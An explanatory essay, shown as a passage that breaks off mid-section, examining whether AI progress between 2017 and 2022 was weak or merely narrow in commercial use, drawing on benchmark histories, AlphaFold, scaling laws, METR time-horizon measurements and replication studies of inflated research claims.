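# Was AI progress weak between 2017 and 2022, or only narrow in its commercial use?

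## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) research moved quickly between 2017 and 2022, producing programs that wrote fluent text, drew pictures from written descriptions and predicted the shapes of proteins. Most people saw few new products that did any of this until 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in conversation. There are two main explanations for this mismatch. One is that the gains were weaker than the research papers made them look. The other is that the gains were large but firms used them in few places, mostly to rank social media posts and advertisements.

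In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. More striking systems followed, and their abilities looked general enough to be worth a great deal of money. By April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, some people who followed the research closely were asking why the systems had not made that money, since several products that had seemed within easy reach did not exist in any form they recognised.

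They had several possible explanations. Laboratory results might not carry over to products without further research. The systems might work but cost too much to run at a profit. Turning a new technique into something popular might take many years, and regulation might lengthen the delay. Companies might be deliberately holding back their best systems. Or the systems might already be providing value inside ordinary products without their users knowing. Only the first explanation is clearly a criticism of the technology. Delay, regulation and deliberate caution would explain why few people could use the technology's abilities without making those abilities any weaker. If the value was hidden, there was less to explain than it seemed. Cost is a borderline case, because a system that needs a roomful of expensive chips to do a clerk's job can do the job in one sense but not in another.

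### The technology in brief

In machine learning, a program finds its own rules from examples, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes f(Wx + b), where W is a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), b is a further set of adjustable numbers, and f is a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The next layer takes the result as its input. For example, a network can take the pixel values of a photograph and output a probability that the picture contains a cat. Neural networks are decades old, and the review *AlphaFold2 and its applications in the fields of biology and medicine* attributes their recent rise to more data, more computing power and better algorithms.

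Training sets the weights. The network makes a prediction on an example, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. Inference means running the finished network on new input. A company pays to train each model once but pays for inference every time somebody uses it, so a free service with a hundred million users may be unaffordable even after the model has been trained.

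*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for machine translation. Many translation systems of the time processed a sentence one word after another, and training was slow because each step depended on the one before. A transformer processes all the words together. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and mixes in information from the others in proportion, a step called attention. In "the kettle boiled until somebody switched it off", the word "it" should draw mostly on "kettle". Computer chips can do many of these calculations at once, which cut training time considerably. The transformer also translated better. From English to German it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations, more than 2 points above the best earlier result.

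A large language model is a large neural network, nearly always a transformer, that learns by predicting the next word in a text. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the text already contains the next word. The same network can then translate, summarise and answer questions, because the training text contains many examples of people doing these things.

Recommender systems predict which items a user will respond to and rank them accordingly. For example, a system might estimate the chance that a user will click on each of several hundred videos, then put the most likely at the top. Recommender systems existed long before the transformer, and many still use simpler methods alongside neural networks.

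Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark measures capability, meaning what a system can do under test, whether or not anyone uses it. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems all score near the maximum, because the scores no longer show which system is better.

### The period in dates

- June 2017: Eight researchers, most of them at Google, publish the transformer.
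- October 2018: Google publishes BERT, a language model with the transformer design.
- December 2018: DeepMind's first AlphaFold outperforms its rivals in a contest in predicting protein structures.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, a language model that writes passable paragraphs.
- October 2019: Google begins to use BERT in its search engine.
- May 2020: OpenAI describes GPT-3, a language model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2.
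- November 2020: A redesigned AlphaFold comes close to laboratory accuracy in the same protein contest.
- June 2021: GitHub, a Microsoft company, previews Copilot, which suggests computer code as a programmer types.
- July 2021: DeepMind publishes AlphaFold's code and opens a free database of its predictions.
- April 2022: OpenAI shows DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions.
- August 2022: Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone may download.
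- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

### What "underwhelming" can mean

Someone who calls these years underwhelming may mean that the systems of 2022 scored little better than those of 2017 on the same test. That is the easiest complaint to check, although the answer depends on how improvement is measured. A rise from 90% to 95% correct is a gain of five percentage points, but it also halves the errors, and the halving matters more to a firm that pays someone to fix each mistake.

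Scores can also rise a great deal without a matching rise in ability outside the test. The test questions may have been in the network's training data, or the test may leave out whatever makes the real job hard. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this an "evaluation gap" and warn that benchmark results alone "cannot reliably predict real-world utility or risk", in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. They were writing about later models, so the warning does not show that the gains of 2017 to 2022 were confined to the tests, but it is a reason to look for evidence beyond the scores from those years.

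A different complaint is that progress fell short of expectations. Vanian (2021) recalled in *A.I. avoids a long, cold winter* that people in 2016 looked forward to self-driving cars for commuters and robots that would cook and serve pizza. In September 2021, companies were still testing the cars in a limited number of cities, and a well-known pizza-robot start-up had moved into food packaging. But Vanian also described clear improvement in software for language and for recognizing objects in pictures. The disappointment was real, but it was relative to a forecast that may have been wrong.

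A small economic effect means that AI added little to output, productivity or profits. This complaint prompted the question of April 2022. Economic effect is a poor guide to the quality of the research, because inferring weak research from weak economic results requires assuming that good research reaches the market promptly. Defenders of the narrow-use reading reject that assumption.

### What "narrow reach" can mean

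Commercial reach is how widely people use a capability to make money, and it can be measured by counting firms or kinds of product. Reach is narrow by the first measure if only a handful of technology companies use deep learning, and by the second if the uses cluster in a few lines of business, such as feeds and advertising, even if many firms are in them. The two measures can give different results, and both can differ from the number of people affected. For example, an advertising system on one large platform involves a single firm and a single kind of product, but it may reach a sizeable part of humanity.

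Counting visible products gives a third picture, but it misses AI in embedded use, meaning AI that improves an existing product without appearing as a product of its own. Much of the period's AI was of this kind. Google Translate looked much the same to its users before and after Google replaced the older statistical method with a neural network in 2016. A phone that unlocks by recognizing its owner's face, or that transcribes voicemail, is still sold as a phone.

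Revenue is the obvious alternative because it gives a single figure in money, but it also misses some of the value. A free service earns nothing directly from the people it helps. Firms that do charge rarely publish how much of their income comes from a better model and how much from more customers or a larger sales force. Low recorded revenue could therefore mean that there was little value, or that the value went to users or was recorded under an older product.

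### AlphaFold: a large advance with little early revenue

AlphaFold shows how much these meanings can differ. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one shape by experiment used to take months or years. Kahn (2025) explains in *Five years on, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold shows why science may be AI's killer app* that DeepMind approached the problem by training a transformer on protein sequences and known structures instead of the text used to train chatbots.

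The benchmark was unusually good because entrants could not look up the answers. Every two years, the organisers of CASP (Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction) ask entrants to predict protein structures that laboratories have recently worked out but not yet made public. In 2018 the first AlphaFold improved accuracy by more than 20% on the hardest category, proteins with little resemblance to any known structure, according to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*, a paper on herpesvirus proteins. The 2020 version was a complete redesign and, by the standard of measured change, a very large advance. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its median error in the position of the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best of 146 entries. An ångström is a ten-billionth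 of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues ran it on 3,144 protein chains that laboratories had deposited in the public archive after the training data ended, leaving out those with close relatives in the training set. The median error was 1.46 ångström. That is higher than in the contest, but the comparison is rough because these were whole chains, while the contest figure covers separate domains, the compact units that make up a chain. Quality varies between proteins. Kahn reports that about 36% of predictions for human proteins are high-confidence, compared with 73% for the bacterium *E. coli*, and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape to predict. AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to each part of a structure, which gives biologists some warning of which parts to distrust.

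Scientists adopted AlphaFold quickly. *AlphaFold reveals the structure of the protein universe* (Hassabis, 2022) announced in July 2022 that the free database would grow from about 1 million predicted structures to over 200 million, and that more than 500,000 researchers had already used it. *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues, 2025) put the number at over 3 million. These are the developer's own counts, and opening the database is weak evidence that a researcher benefited from it. The 2025 article also cites stronger evidence from an outside analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, which suggests that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more new experimental structures, though productive laboratories may also be the quickest to adopt new tools. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Hassabis and Jumper half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry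 for solving a problem that had stood for fifty years (*They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures*, 2024).

Revenue was slow to follow. DeepMind had given away the code and the predictions, and its parent company, Alphabet, set up a separate firm, Isomorphic Labs, in 2021 to design drugs with the technology. Sifted, in *DeepMind AI drug discovery spinout Isomorphic Labs quadruples R&D spend* (2024), found no turnover in the firm's accounts for 2023. The firm lost £17 million after tax in 2022 and £60 million in 2023. Agreements with the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novartis then brought $82.5 million in advance payments, with up to $2.9 billion more if the work met milestones. On 17 November 2026, six years after the contest result, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new investment. Its first drug programmes had not yet reached clinical trials, so the investors were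 still relying on future income.

AlphaFold's low revenue is therefore almost no evidence of how well the system works. It earned little partly because its database is free, and partly because most of the expense in developing drugs comes from testing candidates on patients, long after anyone needs to know the shape of a protein. Kahn judged in November 2025 that AlphaFold's effect on drug discovery was still difficult to assess. Someone who looked only for an economic effect in 2022 would have been right to find almost none, but badly wrong to conclude that the research had failed. AlphaFold is a favourable case, though, because protein structure has a right answer that a laboratory can check, unlike much of the work people hoped to hand to language models.

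Both readings of the period can be partly true. Progress may have been fast in language and protein structure but slow in driving. A single system may also be impressive on average but wrong too often for most paid work. In that case, its use is narrow because it is weak, and evidence for one reading is also evidence for the other.

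## How much benchmark scores rose, and what drove them

Between 2017 and 2022, scores rose on nearly every test that AI researchers followed, and on several tests programs passed the human baseline. The table compares an early result on each test with a later one. The protein scores come from the CASP contest, and the other figures come from the papers that introduced the tests and systems.

| Test | Early result | Later result | Human or laboratory reference |
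|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: name the object in a photograph | 82.7% correct: NASNet, July 2017 | 91.0%: CoCa, May 2022 | 94.9%, on an easier version |
| GLUE: nine language tasks | 72.8: GPT, June 2018 | 90.3: T5, October 2019 | 87.1 |
| SuperGLUE: eight harder language tasks | 71.5: BERT with extra training, May 2019 | 91.3: Vega v2, October 2022 | 89.8 |
| LibriSpeech: transcribe difficult recordings | 7.5% of words wrong: best system before April 2019 | 2.6%: Google, October 2020 | 12.7% |
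| CASP: predict the hardest proteins | 58.9 out of 100: AlphaFold, December 2018 | 87.0: AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | About 90 |
| HumanEval: write short programs | 28.8% solved: Codex, July 2021 | 65.8%: later Codex with CodeT, July 2022 | None published |
| Go | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1: AlphaGo, March 2016 | Beat that AlphaGo 100–0: AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | Lee Sedol |
| StarCraft II | No real progress on the full game: DeepMind's test agents, August 2017 | Above 99.8% of ranked players: AlphaStar, October 2019 | Ranked players |
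| Dota 2 | Beat a professional one against one: OpenAI, August 2017 | Beat the world champion team 2–0: OpenAI Five, April 2019 | World champions |
| Diplomacy, with negotiation in English | No program at a human standard | Top 10% of players in an online league: Cicero, November 2022 | League players |

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people labelled by hand. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022) reports that it holds over fourteen million images in more than twenty thousand categories, although the standard test uses only a thousand. Programs get one guess per picture, but the human figure comes from a version of the test that allows five, so the two scores cannot be compared directly.

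GLUE and SuperGLUE average a program's scores on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook recordings. Its human reference score looks poor because researchers at the Chinese company Baidu obtained it in 2015 from paid online workers, and a careful professional would probably do better. The score in the protein contest is (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8)/4, where P1, P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages of a protein's amino acids that the program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. Specialists treat a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory experiment.

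HumanEval is a set of 164 programming exercises that OpenAI wrote in 2021. A model solves an exercise if its code gives the right outputs in a series of tests. GPT-3 solved none. Codex, a related model that OpenAI trained further on computer code, solved 28.8% on the first attempt, and a later Codex model solved 47.0%. CodeT raised the score further without changing the model. This method had the model write many solutions and its own tests, then chose the solution that agreed best with those tests.

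### Why raw points mislead near the top

A test with a maximum of 100% leaves less and less room for improvement. A program that goes from 50% to 60% gains ten points, which a program already at 95% can never do. The error ratio allows for this by comparing what each system still gets wrong:

error ratio = (1 − new score) / (1 − old score)

A ratio of 1 means no improvement, and a ratio of 0.5 means the new system makes half as many errors. On ImageNet the ratio is (1 − 0.910)/(1 − 0.827) = 0.090/0.173, or about 0.52. On SuperGLUE it is (1 − 0.913)/(1 − 0.715) = 0.087/0.285, or about 0.31. SuperGLUE scores rose 19.8 points, well over twice the 8.3-point rise on ImageNet. The gap is narrower when measured by errors, which fell by about 69% on SuperGLUE and 48% on ImageNet.

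The remaining scored tests fall in the same range, at about 0.36 for GLUE, 0.35 for LibriSpeech, 0.32 for the protein contest and 0.48 for HumanEval. Over a few years, the best systems cut their errors by roughly half to two-thirds.

Errors fell faster on SuperGLUE than on ImageNet. They fell by about 13% a year between the two ImageNet results, which are nearly five years apart, and by about 29% a year between the SuperGLUE results, which are less than three and a half years apart. Deep learning had transformed image recognition in 2012, so much of the easy improvement there was over by 2017, whereas researchers had only just begun applying the transformer to language.

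The ratio has weaknesses. SuperGLUE's average combines several kinds of score, so its distance from 100 is only roughly an error rate, and the same goes for the protein contest. The formula also assumes that a perfect score is possible, but some ImageNet labels are wrong, and a program that names those objects correctly loses points. If one label in twenty were wrong, the real maximum would be 95%, and the ImageNet ratio would fall from 0.52 to (0.950 − 0.910)/(0.950 − 0.827), or about 0.33. Nobody knows the exact maximum, so small differences between systems near the top mean very little.

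### How quickly the tests wore out

GLUE appeared in April 2018, and by July 2019 a program had passed its human reference score. GLUE's designers had by then released a harder replacement, SuperGLUE. Microsoft's DeBERTa model passed the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, about twenty months after the benchmark's release. Douwe Kiela and colleagues wrote in *Dynabench* (2021) that programs once took decades to overtake people on a benchmark, but were doing so within a few years on newer datasets.

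*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found the same tendency in a much broader survey of 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language. A large fraction moved quickly towards saturation. ImageNet scores grew fairly continuously, but scores on other tasks stood still for a time and then jumped, in bursts the survey describes as unforeseen. Many benchmarks were never widely used, so a count of saturated ones includes a good number that few people were trying to beat.

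Saturation makes progress hard to judge. Once systems reach the maximum score on a test, it can't measure further improvement. Scores on its replacement start low, often by design. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that designers often choose questions because current models fail them, which biases the comparison with people. Someone who followed only the newest benchmark would have seen programs do badly in almost any year.

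Dynabench, a website where people write questions for the best current model, was an attempt to deal with this. The difficult questions go into the next round of the test. Another reason its designers wanted fresh questions was that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples, which raises doubts about what the scores mean as well as how fast they rose.

### More computing power

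Much of the improvement came from using more computation to train models. Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Chawla and colleagues recount that AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and began the deep learning boom, had sixty million weights and took six days to train on two graphics chips. Graphics chips suit neural networks because they carry out many simple calculations at once.

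OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by researchers at the research group Epoch AI, used a larger collection of 123 systems and revised the rate to a doubling about every six months from around 2010. Over five years, the first rate gives an increase of about 200,000 times, and the second gives about 1,000 times.

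The computation used to train language models grew far faster than either trend. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 put training at 5.33 × 10²⁰ operations for the larger BERT model and 3.14 × 10²³ for GPT-3, an increase of about 590 times in nineteen months. But by OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that played Go, had used roughly half as much computation as GPT-3, so language models were catching up with budgets that companies had already shown they would pay.

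Growth in training computation slowed after GPT-3. Google's PaLM, an April 2022 language model with 540 billion weights, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, eight times as many as GPT-3 nearly two years earlier. At that rate, training computation doubled about every eight months.

### Getting more from the same computation

Better methods can reach an old score with less computation. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation later image-recognition networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. By 2019, networks needed 44 times less than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every sixteen months. Chips improving at their historical rate would have cut the cost only about elevenfold over those years.

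Language models improved faster. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. But they attributed more of the total improvement to the use of more computation than to better methods.

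The two gains multiply. If computation grew 1,000-fold over five years and better methods halved the computation needed for a given result every eight months, the combined effect would be the same as using about 180,000 times as much computation with the original methods. This is only a rough illustration, because it assumes better methods help small and large models equally.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that AI methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed individual improvements from small models and measured how much efficiency fell each time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total, and adding others from the literature still left the total below a hundredfold.

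Most of the missing gain appeared when the researchers compared models at different sizes. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time, grew as computation increased. By extrapolating this trend, they could account for a gain of about 6,900 times, most of it from the switch to the transformer. The benefit of the better method therefore depended on how much computation a laboratory used. A laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2017 but kept its models small would have gained comparatively little, and much of the benefit went to the few companies that could afford to train large models.

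### The scaling laws

Companies were willing to pay for much larger models partly because they could predict, within limits, what the extra computation would buy. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The measure was loss, which for these models is the average surprise at each next word or word fragment. Loss fell along a smooth curve as the models grew:

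L(N) = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and N₀ is a constant fitted to the results. The formula holds when the model has enough data and training time. Since 10^−0.076 is about 0.84, a model with ten times as many weights has a loss about 16% lower.

Loss followed a similar curve as computation increased, with an exponent of about 0.050. Ten times the computation lowered the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much (2^20). Improvement was reliable, but each further reduction of the same proportion required multiplying computation by the same factor.

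In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected the recipe in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models and fitted a formula that includes the amount of training text:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of tokens, the words and word fragments in the training text. E is the prediction error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can always guess what a writer will put next. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by the limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Epoch AI researchers later refitted the data and got somewhat different constants, so the exact values are less reliable than the shape of the curve.

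Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a laboratory with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives Gopher a predicted loss of 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25, or about 1.99. Most of the avoidable loss, the 0.25, came from too little text. DeepMind then used a similar budget to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predicted loss was 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94.

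Most of the 1.99 was loss that no model could remove, so that small difference amounted to almost a fifth of the avoidable part. Chinchilla also outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. As late as 2021, laboratories had been spending large sums on models that were too big for the amount of data they were trained on, so easy improvements were still available at the end of the period.

A model's loss can fall smoothly as it gets better at predicting text, while its score on a particular skill, such as arithmetic, stays near zero and then rises sharply. A company could use the scaling laws to forecast that a larger model would predict text better, but it had to find out for itself which useful abilities would follow.

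### Putting the early models on the same scale as later ones

Since old benchmarks saturate, they cannot show how a model from 2020 compares with one from 2026. METR, a non-profit organisation in California that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can handle. Kwa and colleagues at METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on the tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

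p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula, p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so the model has an even chance of success when t equals h. This h is called the model's 50% time horizon. It measures task difficulty and, as METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, does not refer to how long a program can work on its own.

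The horizon is about 2 seconds for GPT-2, 9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the first ChatGPT. For an 80% chance of success, the horizon is about 2 seconds for GPT-3 and about 10 seconds for GPT-3.5.

These are very short tasks. In one, which takes a person three seconds, the task is to pick the shell script (a file of commands) from "run.sh", "run.txt", "run.py" and "run.md". Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed every task longer than that. Kwa and colleagues judged that the easiest meaningful step in a real software project takes around ten minutes, and that the shortest job someone might pay for on its own takes around an hour, which is a hundred times GPT-3.5's horizon.

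This is probably the best evidence that AI was still weak in absolute terms in 2022, however fast it had improved. The horizon increased eighteenfold from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, doubling about every nine months. But a user who needed an hour's work done would have noticed no difference, because both models failed at tasks that long.

The early measurements are less reliable than the later ones. OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, so METR tested replacements that OpenAI advertised as equivalent. GPT-2 could not take in enough text for the longer tasks, so METR scored it zero on them. The tasks under a minute were a separate set of multiple-choice and fill-in questions, some of which a model could answer correctly by guessing. METR did not retest the pre-2023 models when it expanded its collection to 228 tasks for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

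Independent checks support the trend more than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the results allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would put GPT-3.5's horizon between about 16 and 83 seconds, still far below ten minutes.

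Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models from 2019 to 2022 had time horizons below the 2 to 30 minute range, so the small difference in difficulty there did not inflate their growth, but it may well have inflated the growth immediately afterwards.

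### The "noob gains" argument

In 2022 a researcher who worked on machine-learning systems argued that AI's recent striking results were a poor guide to future progress. The researcher compared them to "noob gains", lifters' term for the rapid increase in strength that beginners usually see for a few months before they slow down.

According to this argument, the results of the previous three years came from applying one recipe to many problems. The recipe combined the transformer, training on unlabelled data, and ways of dividing a large model among many chips, all of which dated from 2018 or earlier. Only the amount of hardware had changed, and it could not keep growing at the same rate. Chips were improving more slowly, the largest training runs already cost around ten million dollars, and no company would spend billions on services that made no money. The researcher therefore expected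 progress to slow in the most studied areas, with many smaller advances as other fields adopted the recipe.

There was good evidence for much of this. Budgets for language models had caught up with those for game-playing programs in a single burst, and the growth in computation slowed after GPT-3. The scaling laws implied that another improvement of the same proportion would require multiplying the budget by a large factor again. Gundlach and colleagues' later finding also fits, since a field can switch from the LSTM to the transformer only once.

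Those who expected progress to continue also thought hardware was important. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, the essayist Gwern attributed the improvement in deep learning in the two years since GPT-3 almost entirely to hardware and better use of it. But he saw no sign of diminishing returns, and wrote that "the curves have not bent". He also predicted that no later model of PaLM's kind would have more weights, because Chinchilla had shown that the next increase in computation should go into more training. So the two sides could agree that models had stopped growing, but not on whether they would keep improving.

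The forecast about spending was the first to prove wrong. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index estimated that OpenAI used $78 million worth of computation to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that Google used $191 million worth to train Gemini Ultra, announced that December. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about eight times as much computation as training PaLM, and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 200 times as much as PaLM.

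Progress on tests did not slow either. METR found that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with about every nine months between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5. Fithian's easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes could explain some of that speed, but the rapid growth continued beyond it. In METR's revised figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, a doubling time of less than four months.

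By March 2026, it was hard to find tasks long enough to test the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. The range was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated METR's tasks. Cotra had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but within two months thought that forecast much too conservative. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

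The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years as over the two before. The acceleration began in April 2024 and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving a score.

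This part of the later history fits the "noob gains" argument better. Its author had said that hardware alone would not be enough and that further progress would depend on new research, and the acceleration did coincide with a change in method. But the new research arrived within about two years and built on the earlier method. Some critics had argued in 2022 that if so much had been possible with so few new ideas, one more good idea might be enough for several more years of improvement.

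In November 2026, METR assessed progress at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Mowshowitz (2026) reports the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI systems doing part of the research probably caused most of the increase.

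The argument's main mistake was to treat what companies would spend in 2022 as a nearly permanent limit, when that limit applied only to systems that had earned very little. Some replies at the time suggested that more useful models would bring in revenue and investment, which would pay for larger models. ChatGPT started that process a few months later. AI's limited commercial use before 2022 had slowed research, and may also have been a result of slow progress.

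## Whether higher scores meant better abilities

Sceptics accepted that scores rose during the period, but argued that part of the rise had little to do with ability. They said researchers had compared new methods with badly tuned old ones, adjusted their programs to suit one test, or built programs that reached the right answer by a trick. If so, ability rose less than scores did. Several replication studies from 2019 and 2020 help to show how much less, and the amount differs greatly between fields.

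### New photographs for old programs

By 2019 researchers had been comparing programs on the same ImageNet photographs for almost ten years. Someone who tries a hundred versions of a program and publishes the one with the best test score has partly fitted it to those photographs, even if the program never trained on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked how much of the progress came from such fitting by building a new test set. They took 10,000 new photographs from about the same years from Flickr, the source of the originals, and paid online workers to check them under the original instructions. Then they ran programs from a decade of research on the new set.

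Every program did worse, mostly by 10 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss that Recht and colleagues compared to about five years of progress. But the order of the programs hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Between AlexNet and the best program, accuracy rose 26.4 points on the old photographs and 28.2 points on the new ones. If researchers had mostly been fitting their programs to the old photographs, the latest programs would have gained little on the new ones. The best program removed about 61% of AlexNet's errors on the old photographs and about 50% on the new ones, which is a fairly small difference.

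Much of the drop came from the choice of photographs. Recht and colleagues made two more sets from the same pool, using pictures whose labels more workers agreed on. Programs scored about 2 points higher on the set with the highest agreement than on the original test. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest sets, though all had correct labels. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued that random error in measuring the workers' agreement had let harder pictures into the main set. After they corrected for it, only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

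The programs kept their ranking even though their scores dropped, which is good evidence that progress in recognising photographs was real. That evidence covers only the thousand kinds of object in the test, photographed by the same sort of people, so it doesn't show how well the programs would work on pictures from a factory or a hospital. The size of the drop is a reason to distrust claims that programs had passed human level, since scores depended so much on how difficult the pictures were.

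### Gains that disappeared in a fair comparison

Higher scores reflected much less real progress in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar pictures close together so that software can match faces or search for similar images. Researchers competed to find better loss functions and often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 under the same conditions. The researchers used the same network for every method, tuned each method with 50 rounds of automatic search on data separate from the test data, and averaged ten training runs.

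The newer methods were little better than a loss function from 2006. On a test with photographs of birds, the nearest match was correct 68.1% of the time with the 2006 method, and no later method did better. On cars, the 2006 method scored 81.8% and the best newer one 85.5%. On products for sale online, the figures were 73.1% and 76.2%.

Some of the published gains came from using a better network. Before any metric learning, one popular network scored 41.1% on the birds and another scored 51.1%, so a researcher who changed both the network and the loss function could easily credit the wrong one. Many papers also copied low scores for the old methods from a 2016 experiment with poor settings. Researchers commonly chose the final version of a program by its test score. Musgrave and colleagues did not measure how much each fault contributed. Years of reusing the test set had done little harm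 on ImageNet, so the unfair comparisons may well have mattered more than choosing programs by test score.

Pruning removes weights from a trained network so that it can run with less memory and computation, for example on a phone. Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, collected results from 81 papers and could not tell which method was best or how much the field had progressed. A quarter of the papers made no comparison with another pruning method, and another quarter made only one. The papers used 195 combinations of dataset and network, and the most common appeared in just 22 of them. Even the published counts of the operations AlexNet needs ranged from 371 million to 1.5 billion.

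Many of the claimed improvements were below one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. Blalock and colleagues found one heavily pruned network that scored 88% in one run and 61% in another, only because the training examples came in different random batches. Pruning could remove many of a network's weights with little or no loss of accuracy, but switching to a better network design generally helped more.

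The journalist Matthew Hutson collected several such studies in *Science* in May 2020. TechSpot's *Some advances in AI have been exaggerated* summarises his examples, which included a review of search-engine algorithms that found the best result dated from 2009, and a study in which most of the neural recommender systems failed to beat simpler methods. *Running fast standing still* describes two more. The original version of a popular image-generating network matched its successors once researchers used more computation to tune it, and a retuned LSTM, a design from 1997, beat newer networks at predicting text.

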